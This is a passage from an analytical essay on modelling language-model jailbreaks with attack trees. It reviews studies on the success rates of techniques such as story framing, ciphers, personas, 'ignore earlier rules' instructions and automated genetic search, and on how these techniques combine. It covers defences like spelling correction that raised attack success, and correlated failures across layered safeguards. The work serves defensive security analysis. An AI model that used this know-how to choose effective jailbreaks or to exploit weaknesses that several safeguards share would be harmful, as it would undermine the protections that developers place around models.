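Adapting doesn't always work, though. *SoK* tested the same search against open models with a guard that checks requests for risky intent, and the guard lowered the search's success rate by 81 percentage points. The search could respond to the guard's decisions but wasn't designed to beat that particular guard, so an attack built for that purpose might do better.

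### Patches and replacements

Leaf values also change over time. Developers retrain models, add filters, block prompts they have seen, and eventually replace the model. Chu and colleagues found that their most successful method scored 88% on Llama 3 and 55% on its successor, Llama 3.1. In *SoK*, the same 16 techniques averaged 39% on GPT-4.1 and less than 5% on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced.

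An analyst could not have found the newer values by scaling down the older ones, because the strongest technique changed from encoding against GPT-4.1 to search against GPT-5.2. Each leaf needs a new test, and its value should carry the test date and model version. *SoK* treats its own results for hosted models as measurements from a particular date, because outside testers can't keep a provider's system from changing.

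An engineer's estimate of how often a valve fails usually improves as the record of failures grows. But a record of successful jailbreaks may become less useful for prediction, because developers can use it to decide what to fix.

Leaves for published weights are different because nobody can patch a copy that an attacker has already downloaded. A technique that works on that copy will keep working, and new techniques can only add to the attacker's options.

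### Costs, ranges and rough values

One could still argue that the problem lies with probabilities, and that a cost would make a better leaf value. Feng and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need 223, 320 and 484 attempts to unlock 95% of the requests for three combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions from 200 attempts per request gave 197, 382 and 466. These are close enough for planning, although 223 is barely more than the 200 attempts already measured. Attempts also convert easily into money. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o and unlocked half of the requests.

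Costs take persistence into account, and an analyst can add them at an AND gate without knowing whether the steps succeed independently. But they depend on the model, requests, judge and settings just as much as probabilities do. They also need a stated target, since succeeding on half of the requests costs much less than succeeding on 95%. When no attempt succeeds, the test gives only a lower limit on the cost, as with FAR.AI's figures for the strongest models.

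A range shows the effect of the settings more openly than a single number. Maple and colleagues argue that the top of the range is not enough even if attackers choose the best settings, because different settings work on different requests. When they tested an attack that rewrites its prompts automatically, the best of three templates worked on 69% of requests against Mistral-7B, but 88% of requests succeeded with at least one of the three. The top of the range is therefore too low for an attacker who tries several settings, and too high for one who copies a technique without knowing how to set it up. Separate columns for these two kinds of attacker would be more useful than a midpoint.

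Whether a rough value is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a technique's success rate on a particular request is somewhere between 2% and 20%, and attempts are independent. An attacker who can try 200 times has at least a 98% chance of success, so the defender should treat the leaf as open and needn't measure the rate more precisely. If query limits allow only five attempts, the chance is between 10% and 67%, and a better measurement could change what the defender does.

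Rough values are also enough to decide what to test next, or to choose between two defences when their ranges don't overlap and the test conditions match. The analyst needs only one confirmed success to mark a leaf "possible".

They are much less useful for calculating a small probability at the root. If an AND gate has three independent leaves, each with a probability between 2% and 20%, the product could be anything from 0.0008% to 0.8%, a thousandfold difference.

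## Do techniques combine as the gates say?

Accurate success rates at every leaf don't guarantee an accurate rate for the whole tree if one technique changes how well another works. Suppose setting a request in a story works 10% of the time and translating it works 5% of the time. Both techniques belong under the OR gate at 1.2 in the example tree. An attacker who tries them in two independent messages has a 14.5% chance that at least one works. An attacker who can send only one message should choose the story, which gives 10%. No version of the OR gate gives less than 10%, because an extra successful step in a monotone tree can't turn success into failure. Ordinary gates also ignore order, so the tree gives a translated story the same success rate as a story written around a translation.

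But attackers often put several techniques into one message or conversation, as most of the students did in the exercise run by Giarrusso and colleagues. A message with both techniques may do worse than the story alone, because an attacker can ignore a spare option, but every part of a message affects the reply. The tree shows the same two completed leaves whether the techniques are separate options or combined in one message.

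### Combining 12 techniques in pairs

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested combinations directly. They chose 12 simple ways of changing a request, such as translating it, encoding it or giving the model a role. A language model made each change by following fixed instructions. Bugnot and colleagues combined two changes by passing the output of the first to the second, which gave 132 ordered pairs (12 × 11). They applied these pairs to 520 harmful requests and tried the results on DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. A reply counted as a success only if it was unsafe and did what the original request asked.

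Most of the changes were weak on their own. The average success rate was 11.9% on DeepSeek, 14.8% on GPT-3.5 and 7.0% on GPT-4. The exception was setting the request in a story, which worked on 47% to 70% of requests, depending on the model. No other change worked on more than 25% of requests on any model.

The first measure is persistence, which the paper calls completeness. A pair persists on a request if both changes are still recognizable in the final prompt. Checking this makes for a fairer test of the gates, because if the second change erases the first, the attacker hasn't completed both steps, and a failure isn't evidence about how the steps combine. For the median pair on DeepSeek, both changes persisted in only 134 of the 520 prompts. Pairs that scrambled the characters first usually didn't persist, because the scrambled text interfered with the second change.

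Bugnot and colleagues then excluded the pairs below the median for each model. A cut at the median always removes about half, so their finding that roughly half of the pairs failed to persist is less informative than the figure of 134 prompts.

The second measure is synergy, which the paper calls validity. A pair shows synergy if its success rate on the requests where both changes persisted is higher than the success rate of either change alone. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests, and no pair passed both on all three models.

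The other pairs don't all count against the gates. A pair that does exactly as well as its better ingredient agrees with the maximum rule. Only pairs that do worse contradict it, and Bugnot and colleagues don't count these separately from pairs that made no difference. Their charts use one colour for both. But the results they describe include clear losses:

- Adding another change before the story consistently gave a lower success rate than the story alone. With the story first, the results were generally lower still. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists a chain with a story among the successful ones, which is hard to reconcile with this.
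- Bugnot and colleagues also combined an instruction to ignore earlier rules with four ways of altering the wording. Both changes persisted in an average of 338 prompts, but the average success rate was 0.76%. The four alterations had averaged 5.1% on their own across the three models.

Adding the instruction to ignore earlier rules reduced success by about 85%. Under an OR gate, it should have made little difference, because it almost never worked alone.

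Order also mattered, as the results for stories and scrambled characters show. Both orders can work, at different rates, so an analyst who used a sequential AND to require one order would wrongly count the other as a failure.

The effects also depended on the model. Of the 11 possible pairs that start with one particular change, the paper marks 7 as gains on GPT-3.5 and only one on GPT-4. It marks that one pair as a gain on all three models, which seems to contradict the finding that no pair helped on all of them. The two results are consistent if the paper measures each gain only against the first change used alone.

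The figure of 5% to 14% is rough. Any increase counts as synergy, however small, and a success rate of 10% on 134 requests has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A pair that works no better than the stronger of its two changes could therefore count as synergy by chance. The rates also cover different sets of requests, since pairs are measured only on requests where both changes persisted, while single changes are measured on all 520. The losses with stories are more convincing because they recur across many chains.

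The experiment also combines techniques mechanically, without anyone checking whether the result makes sense. A person might combine them better, but the student exercise gives little evidence of this. The pair of techniques with the most successes in that exercise worked in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. One of the two techniques worked in 31.1% of all the combined attacks that included it, so the other may have added nothing. With only 20 conversations, the pair's true success rate could be from about 15% to 52%.

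### When a technique does worse than asking plainly

A jailbreak technique can even do worse than asking plainly. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks with the plain request on 100 harmful requests, giving each method the same number of attempts. They counted a request as a success if any attempt obtained the forbidden help.

Three of the attacks give the model a fixed persona. With five attempts per request, the plain wording worked on 7 of the 100 requests for GPT-4o, and the persona attacks worked on none. On Claude Sonnet 4, the plain wording worked on 5 requests, one persona attack worked on 1, and the other two worked on none. On Vicuna, an older open model, each persona attack worked on 95 to 100 requests, and the plain wording worked on 58. Luo and Han think developers have since trained their models against fixed personas.

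The pattern extends beyond personas. For three of the six models, the table shows how many of the 19 attacks did better or worse than the plain request.

| Model | Better than plain | Same | Worse than plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the 12 losses ranged from one to eight requests, so several could be due to chance. The plain request seldom worked on that model, which left little room for larger losses. A technique's effect also depends heavily on the target model. One way of disguising the text raised the number of successes from 8 to 80 on GPT-4o but lowered it from 6 to 0 on Claude Sonnet 4.

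In all four losses on Vicuna, another language model wrote the attack prompts. These attacks had 80 attempts per request and succeeded on between 70 and 91 of the 100 requests, while repeating the plain wording 80 times succeeded on 98.

A larger benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), found a similar split between models. It applied 11 attacks to 264 requests and tested eight models with published weights. The attacks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests.

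Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons. The models may have misunderstood the altered requests, the automated judges may have made mistakes, or the settings for generating replies may have affected the results. The models may also have refused because they recognized the form of a jailbreak. In that case, disguising a harmful request makes it easier to recognize. A developer can train a model to respond this way, but the model may then refuse harmless requests written in the same form.

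FAR.AI's techniques with negative marginal lift fit the same pattern. These losses don't mislead an analyst who uses the maximum at the OR gate if the tree also includes the simpler attack, because an attacker who finds that a persona doesn't help can leave it out. The example tree has no leaf for asking plainly. It needs one because on Claude Sonnet 4 that leaf would have had a higher value than 12 of the 19 techniques.

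### AutoJailbreak's graph of improvements

In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to map how jailbreak methods depend on one another. They reviewed 28 attacks and 12 defences and arranged many of them in directed graphs without loops. An arrow from one method to another means that the second improves on part of the first.

The result looks like an attack tree, but its arrows connect earlier methods to later ones rather than a goal to the steps that achieve it. An attacker can use the later method without carrying out the earlier one, so the graph has no minimal attacks, and an analyst can't calculate a cost or a probability from it. The graph does imply that, if each arrow marks a real improvement, an attack that merges the best parts should do at least as well as the methods it came from.

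Lu and colleagues built two merged attacks, each from four published methods. One uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising prompts, changes them and repeats. The other uses a second language model that rewrites the prompt after seeing each reply. They tested both attacks on 96 harmful requests and eight models, and compared each with two of its four methods. The table gives the success rates of the better of those two methods and of the merged attack.

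| Model | Genetic: better ingredient | Genetic: merged | Rewriting: better ingredient | Rewriting: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.1% | 91.7% | 18.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4 | 77.1% | 65.6% | 30.2% | 80.2% |
| Vicuna | 77.1% | 99.0% | 28.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 63.5% | 5.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 | 7.3% | 40.0% | 40.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen | 88.5% | 99.0% | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| Mistral | 88.5% | 99.0% | 63.5% | 43.8% |
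| Claude | 11.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 39.6% |

The merged attack did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, and worse in the other five. On GPT-4, the merged genetic attack succeeded on 65.6% of requests (63), compared with 77.1% (74) for one of its ingredients, a gap that could be due to chance. The loss on Mistral, 42 requests against 61, is less likely to be. The paper's text mentions losses of only 4.2 and 6.2 points for the merged rewriting attack and leaves out the 19.7-point loss on Mistral.

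These losses may have occurred because Vicuna and Mistral wrote worse prompts than GPT-3.5, rather than because the ingredients interfere with each other. The merged rewriting attack usually had the target model write the prompts, while the attacks it was compared with used GPT-3.5. The previous section described how much a change of helper model can matter.

The tables also contain entries that look like copying errors. Lu and colleagues classify every reply as harmful help, a refusal, or off the point. On GPT-3.5, the merged rewriting attack has the same three percentages as one of its component attacks. One genetic attack has the same three percentages on GPT-3.5 as on Vicuna, and two defences have the same three on GPT-4. Some other rows don't add up to 100%. In an accuracy check, the automated judge also missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks. The models date from 2024 or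 earlier, so the results are useful as examples of what can happen, but not as current leaf values.

### Defences that help the attacker

AutoJailbreak's results for defences are a more serious problem for the gates, because a defence node can't represent a defence that makes an attack more likely to succeed.

Lu and colleagues tested four defences that rewrite or trim the prompt before the model answers it. One corrects spelling, one removes randomly chosen text, one works out the user's intention, and one summarizes the request. The attacks in the table are six fixed sets of instructions that tell the model to ignore its restrictions.

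| Model | No defence | Correct spelling | Remove text | Analyse intention | Summarize | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.5% | 45.8% | 36.5% | 26.6% | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 4.3% | 28.5% | 15.6% | 9.0% | 39.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen | 50.2% | 83.3% | 62.2% | 25.7% | 80.4% | 0.3% |
| Mistral | 87.5% | 60.8% | 78.0% | 53.8% | 50.5% | 0.2% |

On Qwen, correcting the spelling raised the attacks' success rate from 50.2% to 83.3%. Across six attacks and 96 requests, successes rose from 289 to 480, an increase far too large to be chance. All four defences raised the rate on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 but lowered it on Mistral.

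Lu and colleagues don't explain the increases. Perhaps rewriting removes the features by which a model detects a jailbreak. That would fit the pattern on Llama 3, which refused almost all of the original attacks and so had the most detection to disrupt. Mistral seldom refused them, so rewriting could disrupt little there.

Spelling correction can be very effective against another kind of attack, which uses strings of apparently meaningless characters designed to make Llama 2 comply. It cut that attack's success rate from 100% to 3.6%. An analyst who tested only that attack would record spelling correction as an excellent defence.

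The combined defence kept the success rate below 1% on all four models, although it includes spelling correction and summarizing. A language model first sorts prompts into harmless and harmful, then sends the harmful ones to a suitable pair of rewriting methods. Each method rewrites the prompt, and the target model answers both versions. A filter then checks the answers, and another model chooses between them. None of the single defences had this filter, so it may explain most of the improvement. The result doesn't show that the rewriting methods stopped helping the attacker once Lu and colleagues combined them.

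More recent work confirms that a defence can backfire. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open models with 100 public jailbreak prompts written in ordinary, fluent text, which might set up a role or a hypothetical situation, for example. One defence changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, gets a reply to each copy and follows the majority. Its designers proved that it works under certain conditions, one of which is that a few character changes destroy the attack. Fluent prompts don't meet that condition, and the random changes made the attacks succeed more often.

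Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to the broken condition. Hughes and colleagues' results make the increase less surprising, because their attack consisted only of small random changes to the text. The majority vote should protect against an occasional copy that succeeds by chance, but it can't help if the changes make most copies more likely to succeed.

Other defences in the same study had no effect. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text caught none of the jailbreaks in 3,000 records. Another defence deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks what remains, and its results didn't change with the amount deleted. Including an ineffective defence in an attack tree does no harm if the analyst assumes it has no effect. A defence that backfires is worse, because an analyst who makes the same assumption will underestimate the attacker.

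### When a disguise spoils the answer

The techniques so far are alternatives under one OR gate, but the children of an AND gate can also be coupled. In the example tree, the request has to pass the input filter (1.1) and the answer has to be correct enough to use (1.4). A disguise that helps the request pass the filter can also make the answer less correct.

Suppose a light disguise passes the filter 20% of the time and 90% of the resulting answers are correct. A heavy disguise passes 90% of the time, but only 30% of the answers are correct. If an attack has no other obstacles, the light disguise produces a correct answer 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time and the heavy one 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. An analyst who enters the best value at each node will take 90% for the filter from the heavy disguise and 90% for correctness from the light one. The AND gate then gives 81%, three times the rate of the better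 disguise.

To measure this effect, testers need questions that have known answers but that a model will refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, created them from harmless mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions. They instructed or trained some models to refuse all questions on the subject. For another model, they reworded mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, so that its existing training would make it refuse them. They then applied eight kinds of attack and checked the answers.

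The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy under the jailbreak covers only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model gets 80% right normally and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Fine-tuning the model to answer and showing it many examples of compliance caused almost no loss of accuracy. Some attacks that use a second model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku with the reworded problems, the largest loss was 26%, even though the attacks with the highest success rates got answers more than 99% of the time.

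Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack gets past refusals and how much it reduces accuracy, so the OR gate at 1.2 can select the wrong technique. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of the mathematics problems. An attack that cuts that accuracy by 91% leaves it solving about 8%, even if the model never refuses. An attack that gets past refusals only 20% of the time but doesn't reduce accuracy would produce a correct answer 19% of the time. The second attack's failures are also easier for the attacker to notice and retry, because a refusal is obvious, whereas a wrong answer may look right.

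Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed the maximum amount of reasoning.

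Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use a code or cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding them. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, and accuracy fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions of recall. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the set that demands the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that demands the least.

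Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from stronger models when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The difference may come from the choice of attacks. In their tests, the attacks that caused the largest losses had a second model rewrite the prompt. Rewriting can distract from the question or alter it, and a stronger target can't recover information that the rewrite removed. Zhu and colleagues used 28 jailbreaks, none of which needs a second model to construct it. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, which makes the loss smaller.

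Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's filter for dangerous biology, using 25 harmful prompts. Some complex ciphers passed it 52% to 92% of the time but, much like the heavy disguise above, reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Prompts from an automated search (leaf 1.2.5 in the example tree) passed it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Further searching made the prompts better at passing the filter without reducing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text added by the search affects the filter but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore that text and answer normally.

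Getting past the filter therefore weakens the answer with some techniques and barely affects it with others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers' safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. This seems right for a defender who has to consider the best available attack, but the evidence comes from five models made by one company and uses harmless substitutes for dangerous questions. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

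### A leaf for every combination

One can reply that these results count only against trees with the wrong leaves. If a story and a translation interfere with each other, the analyst can give the combination its own leaf with a measured success rate. The OR gate then takes the best of the three attacks, so the combination's poor result does not lower the gate's value. Each order of the same two techniques can also have its own leaf. A disguise that gets past the filter but spoils the answer can be a single leaf, valued by how often the whole attack produces something usable. If a defence backfires, the analyst only has to update the values of the leaves it affects.

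This reply is logically sound and corrects every error described above, but it requires many measurements. Twelve techniques give 12 single leaves, 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. Testing all of them on 520 requests takes about 760,000 responses per model. Even 520 requests are slightly too few to compare weak attacks reliably. A tester needs about 680 requests per attack to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 10% from one of 15%.

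The example tree grows in the same way. The 12 leaves of branch 1 form 48 minimal attacks if each is a separate action, but an attacker can also use several techniques at once under any of the four OR gates. Counting every selection with at least one leaf under each gate gives 3 × 63 × 3 × 3 = 1,701 combinations, before considering order. An analyst who doesn't trust the gates may therefore need 1,701 measurements instead of 12. Each model also needs new measurements, because the pairs that helped in Bugnot and colleagues' study didn't help on all three models.

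If each leaf is a complete attack, the gates also lose much of their purpose, because the AND gate has nothing to combine and the root value is just the largest leaf value. The analyst can no longer use the tree to predict what happens when the defender changes one safeguard, since that could alter every leaf.

A compromise is to keep the single techniques as leaves and add only the combinations that work better than their component techniques. The tree can leave out combinations that do worse, because an attacker has no reason to use them. In Bugnot and colleagues' study, this would add about 7 to 18 leaves per model instead of 132, although the researchers had to test all the pairs to find them. A statistical model with interaction terms can estimate many combinations from fewer trials.

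The compromise works less well across an AND gate. A technique with a low success rate against refusals may still be the best choice if it leaves the answer intact, so the analyst can't discard it by looking at node 1.2 alone. For attacks that pass through an AND gate, the tester has to run the complete message through the whole system and check the final answer.

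## Is a stack of safeguards an AND gate?

Node 1 of the example tree is an AND gate because an attacker has to get past every safeguard around the assistant. Real safeguards fail some of the time, and a defender wants to know how often they all fail together. If an attack gets past each of two safeguards 10% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 1%.

This calculation is the main numerical argument for adding layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and notes that the multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this condition matters. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together,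 they would all fail in 10% of cases, and nine of the ten techniques would add nothing.

### Common causes

Reliability engineers have worked for decades on common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate protections at once, as when a flood stops both backup pumps in a basement. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, reports that past safety assessments of nuclear plants found such failures to be the main reason redundant systems were unavailable.

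The standard correction is the beta factor, which comes from the nuclear industry and dates from 1974. Beta (β) is the fraction of a unit's failures that have a shared cause. If a unit fails at rate λ, shared causes account for βλ and the unit's own faults for (1 − β)λ.

Suppose each of two safeguards misses 10% of attacks, and β, the fraction of those misses that come from a shared cause, is 0.1. The shared cause then defeats both safeguards in 1% of attacks. Each safeguard also fails separately in 9% of attacks, and these separate failures coincide in 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.8%. The total is about 1.8%, nearly twice the 1% found by multiplying the two miss rates. An analyst can draw this as an OR gate whose two children are the shared cause and an AND gate over the separate failures.

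With ten such safeguards, independent failures almost never coincide, but the 1% chance of the common cause remains. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered controls on generative AI, states formally that a developer can't use extra layers to certify a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause. Improving the individual layers doesn't help either, so the developer has to reduce what they share, which may include training data, base models, policies and infrastructure.

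Engineers estimate β from operating records, or ask experts to score a checklist of factors such as how far apart the units are, how similar they are and how well the staff are trained. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the method. The original works well for two redundant units but is too pessimistic for larger systems, partly because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit.

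β is hard to apply to attackers. A record of pump failures reflects how often floods happen, but an attacker who finds a weakness shared by every filter can use it every time. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, puts its β at no more than 0.15. That figure comes from the share of attack types in its own classification that don't depend on what a particular layer inspects. The share doesn't measure how often attackers will choose those types.

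### Attacks that are hard for every detector

Two safeguards can fail together even if neither affects the other and no single fault disables both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, drew this lesson from research on software reliability. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. But Littlewood and Strigini call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct".

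The best-known evidence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. Programmers worked separately from the same specification, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites a newer study of programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

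Littlewood and Strigini explain the effect with two intrusion detectors, A and B. For any particular attack x, A has a probability θA(x) of missing it and B a probability θB(x), and they assume that the two misses are independent for that attack. Averaged over all attacks, the result is:

P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

QA and QB are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B.

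Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of easy attacks and 18% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are easy. Each detector misses 10% of attacks on average. Together they miss 0.04% of the easy attacks and 3.24% of the hard ones, which averages 1.64%. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard will use only those and succeed 3.24% of the time, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the two averages.

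If the attacks that are hard for A are easy for B, and vice versa, an attack of either kind gets past both detectors only 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36% of the time, which is less often than if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing layers whose strengths cover each other's weaknesses. The two best detectors therefore don't always make the best pair. To find a good pair, a defender needs separate miss rates for each type of attack, but most tests of intrusion detectors at the time reported only an average.

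Whether redundancy helps also depends on the attack. In another of their examples, an attacker wants to break into all of several servers that provide the same service. The same AND gate describes this attack whether or not the servers share a weakness. If each server has its own password, the attacker's work grows with the number of servers. But if they all run software with the same back door, breaking into all of them takes hardly more work than breaking into one.

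### From correlation to a joint rate

When two safeguards judge the same prompt, a single number is enough to correct the product. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a prompt gets past each safeguard, and let ρ be the correlation between the two events. The probability that the prompt gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation for yes-or-no events, so it holds whatever makes the failures coincide. If each safeguard has a 0.1 probability of failing and ρ is 0, the chance that both fail is 1%. If ρ is 0.4, the chance is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%. A prompt that gets past the first safeguard then has a 46% chance of getting past the second, instead of 10%.

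Approximate corrections for correlation can be very inaccurate. *CivicShield* multiplies its estimated bypass rates, then adjusts the product for layers that rely on a similar understanding of the text. It raises the product to the power 1 − ρ and multiplies the result by the worst layer's bypass rate raised to the power ρ. An analyst who used a measured correlation of 0.4 for ρ would get 2.5% for the two layers above, little more than half the exact figure.

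A low correlation between two safeguards' failures is also easy to misread, because the correlation can reach 1 only if both safeguards have the same failure rate. Suppose one lets through 3% of prompts and the other 72%. Even if every prompt that gets past the stricter safeguard also gets past the weaker one, the correlation is only 0.11.

### Seven safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured these correlations for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model with weak safety training. They repeated the work with the more cautious Llama-2-7b. The attacks used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They ran every search three times with different random starting points, which gives 300 attempts for each figure.

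Their main attack was a genetic search, like one of the merged attacks in *AutoJailbreak*. The search took account of the safeguard. It also started from prompts it had already found against the undefended model, so the defended model faced more searching than the undefended one.

The table shows how often attacks on Vicuna succeeded with each safeguard alone. The rewriting attack, in which another language model revises the prompts, was a later check. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless prompts, similar in subject to the harmful ones, that received no answer.

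| Safeguard | What it does | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | blocks prompts with improbable stretches of text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | blocks prompts with odd surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | reads the model's activity at an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | does the same at a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
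| Guard model | classifies prompts and answers with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | alters four copies of the prompt and follows the majority reply | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Against the genetic search, the guard cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, the perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. A safeguard's effect can depend heavily on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried a fixed string of the kind automated searches produce, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search.

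### Same requests, same prompts, same stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that people often treat as one:

- Do the same requests succeed against both safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both?
- How often does an attack on the assembled stack succeed?

The correlation formula applies only when the same prompt is tried against both safeguards. Suppose prompt A gets a request past the filter but not the guard, and prompt B gets the same request past the guard but not the filter. The request has then got past each safeguard, but no single prompt has got it past both. Testing the safeguards separately can't show whether an attacker would find a prompt that beats the whole stack.

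Running the safeguards in sequence adds a further complication, because a safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives. An attacker may also be able to defeat the safeguards one at a time, as the next section describes.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model, and ran every prompt through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts, so the model gave its usual reply both times. As a result, the two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1, which could be mistaken for a serious shared weakness. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard 786.

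Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the same prompts through the undefended model. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but this comparison showed that hardly any of them would have succeeded even without the probe. A defender who entered its 64% block rate at a leaf would greatly overstate the protection.

### How much agreement comes from the attack

The results for separate attacks need another control because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Even two runs of the same attack against the undefended model therefore succeed on many of the same requests. On Vicuna, the correlation between such runs averaged 0.620, although no safeguard was present to cause it.

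For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the control, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind the control differed from one another by up to 0.094, so the study gives no evidence that any pair fails together more than the attack alone would explain.

Request difficulty accounts for much of the agreement. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. In a fitted statistical model where difficulty is the only shared factor, its estimated contribution is 83%. On Llama 2, the adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%.

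Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different explanation. All seven safeguards surround the same model, so an input that disrupts the model's safety training might also cause errors in a probe or a vote that depends on the model's behaviour. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't require it. The AND gate's product rule fails whether the safeguards share a fault or just fail on the same hard requests. The cause does affect the remedy, because replacing one filter with a more unusual design may not help much if the underlying model readily complies with certain requests.

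Nearly every request that got past the guard in one set of attacks also got past the likelihood filter in the other, even though the correlation between their failures was only 0.110. This follows because the guard failed only 3% of the time, and 0.110 is about the highest correlation that the two failure rates allow. The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were lower, down to 0.014, but with so few failures, a low correlation doesn't show that the guard fails on different requests.

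### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the genetic search on Vicuna against whole stacks of safeguards, where any one safeguard could block the attack. Because the guard dominated the full stack, they also tested the other six safeguards without it, and four pairs of safeguards.

The table compares the results with two predictions. The product is the separate success rates multiplied together, which is what an AND gate would give if the members failed independently. The overlap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed use, is the share of requests that beat every member when each is attacked separately.

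| Stack | Product | Overlap | Best member alone | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter + token-anomaly check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle probe + early probe | 55% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe + refusal-priming prompt | 55% | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly check + perturbation vote | 48% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six members, no guard | 14% | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven members | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

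For the six members without the guard, multiplying the rates gives 14%, about a quarter of the measured 57%. Most of this error comes from counting the model's own resistance six times, because the undefended model already resists 26% of the attacks and each of the six rates includes that resistance. The bank tree calculation in the second section made a similar mistake by charging the thief twice for phishing. Counting the model's own resistance once and then multiplying by the change each safeguard makes gives about 64%, which is slightly too high but much closer.

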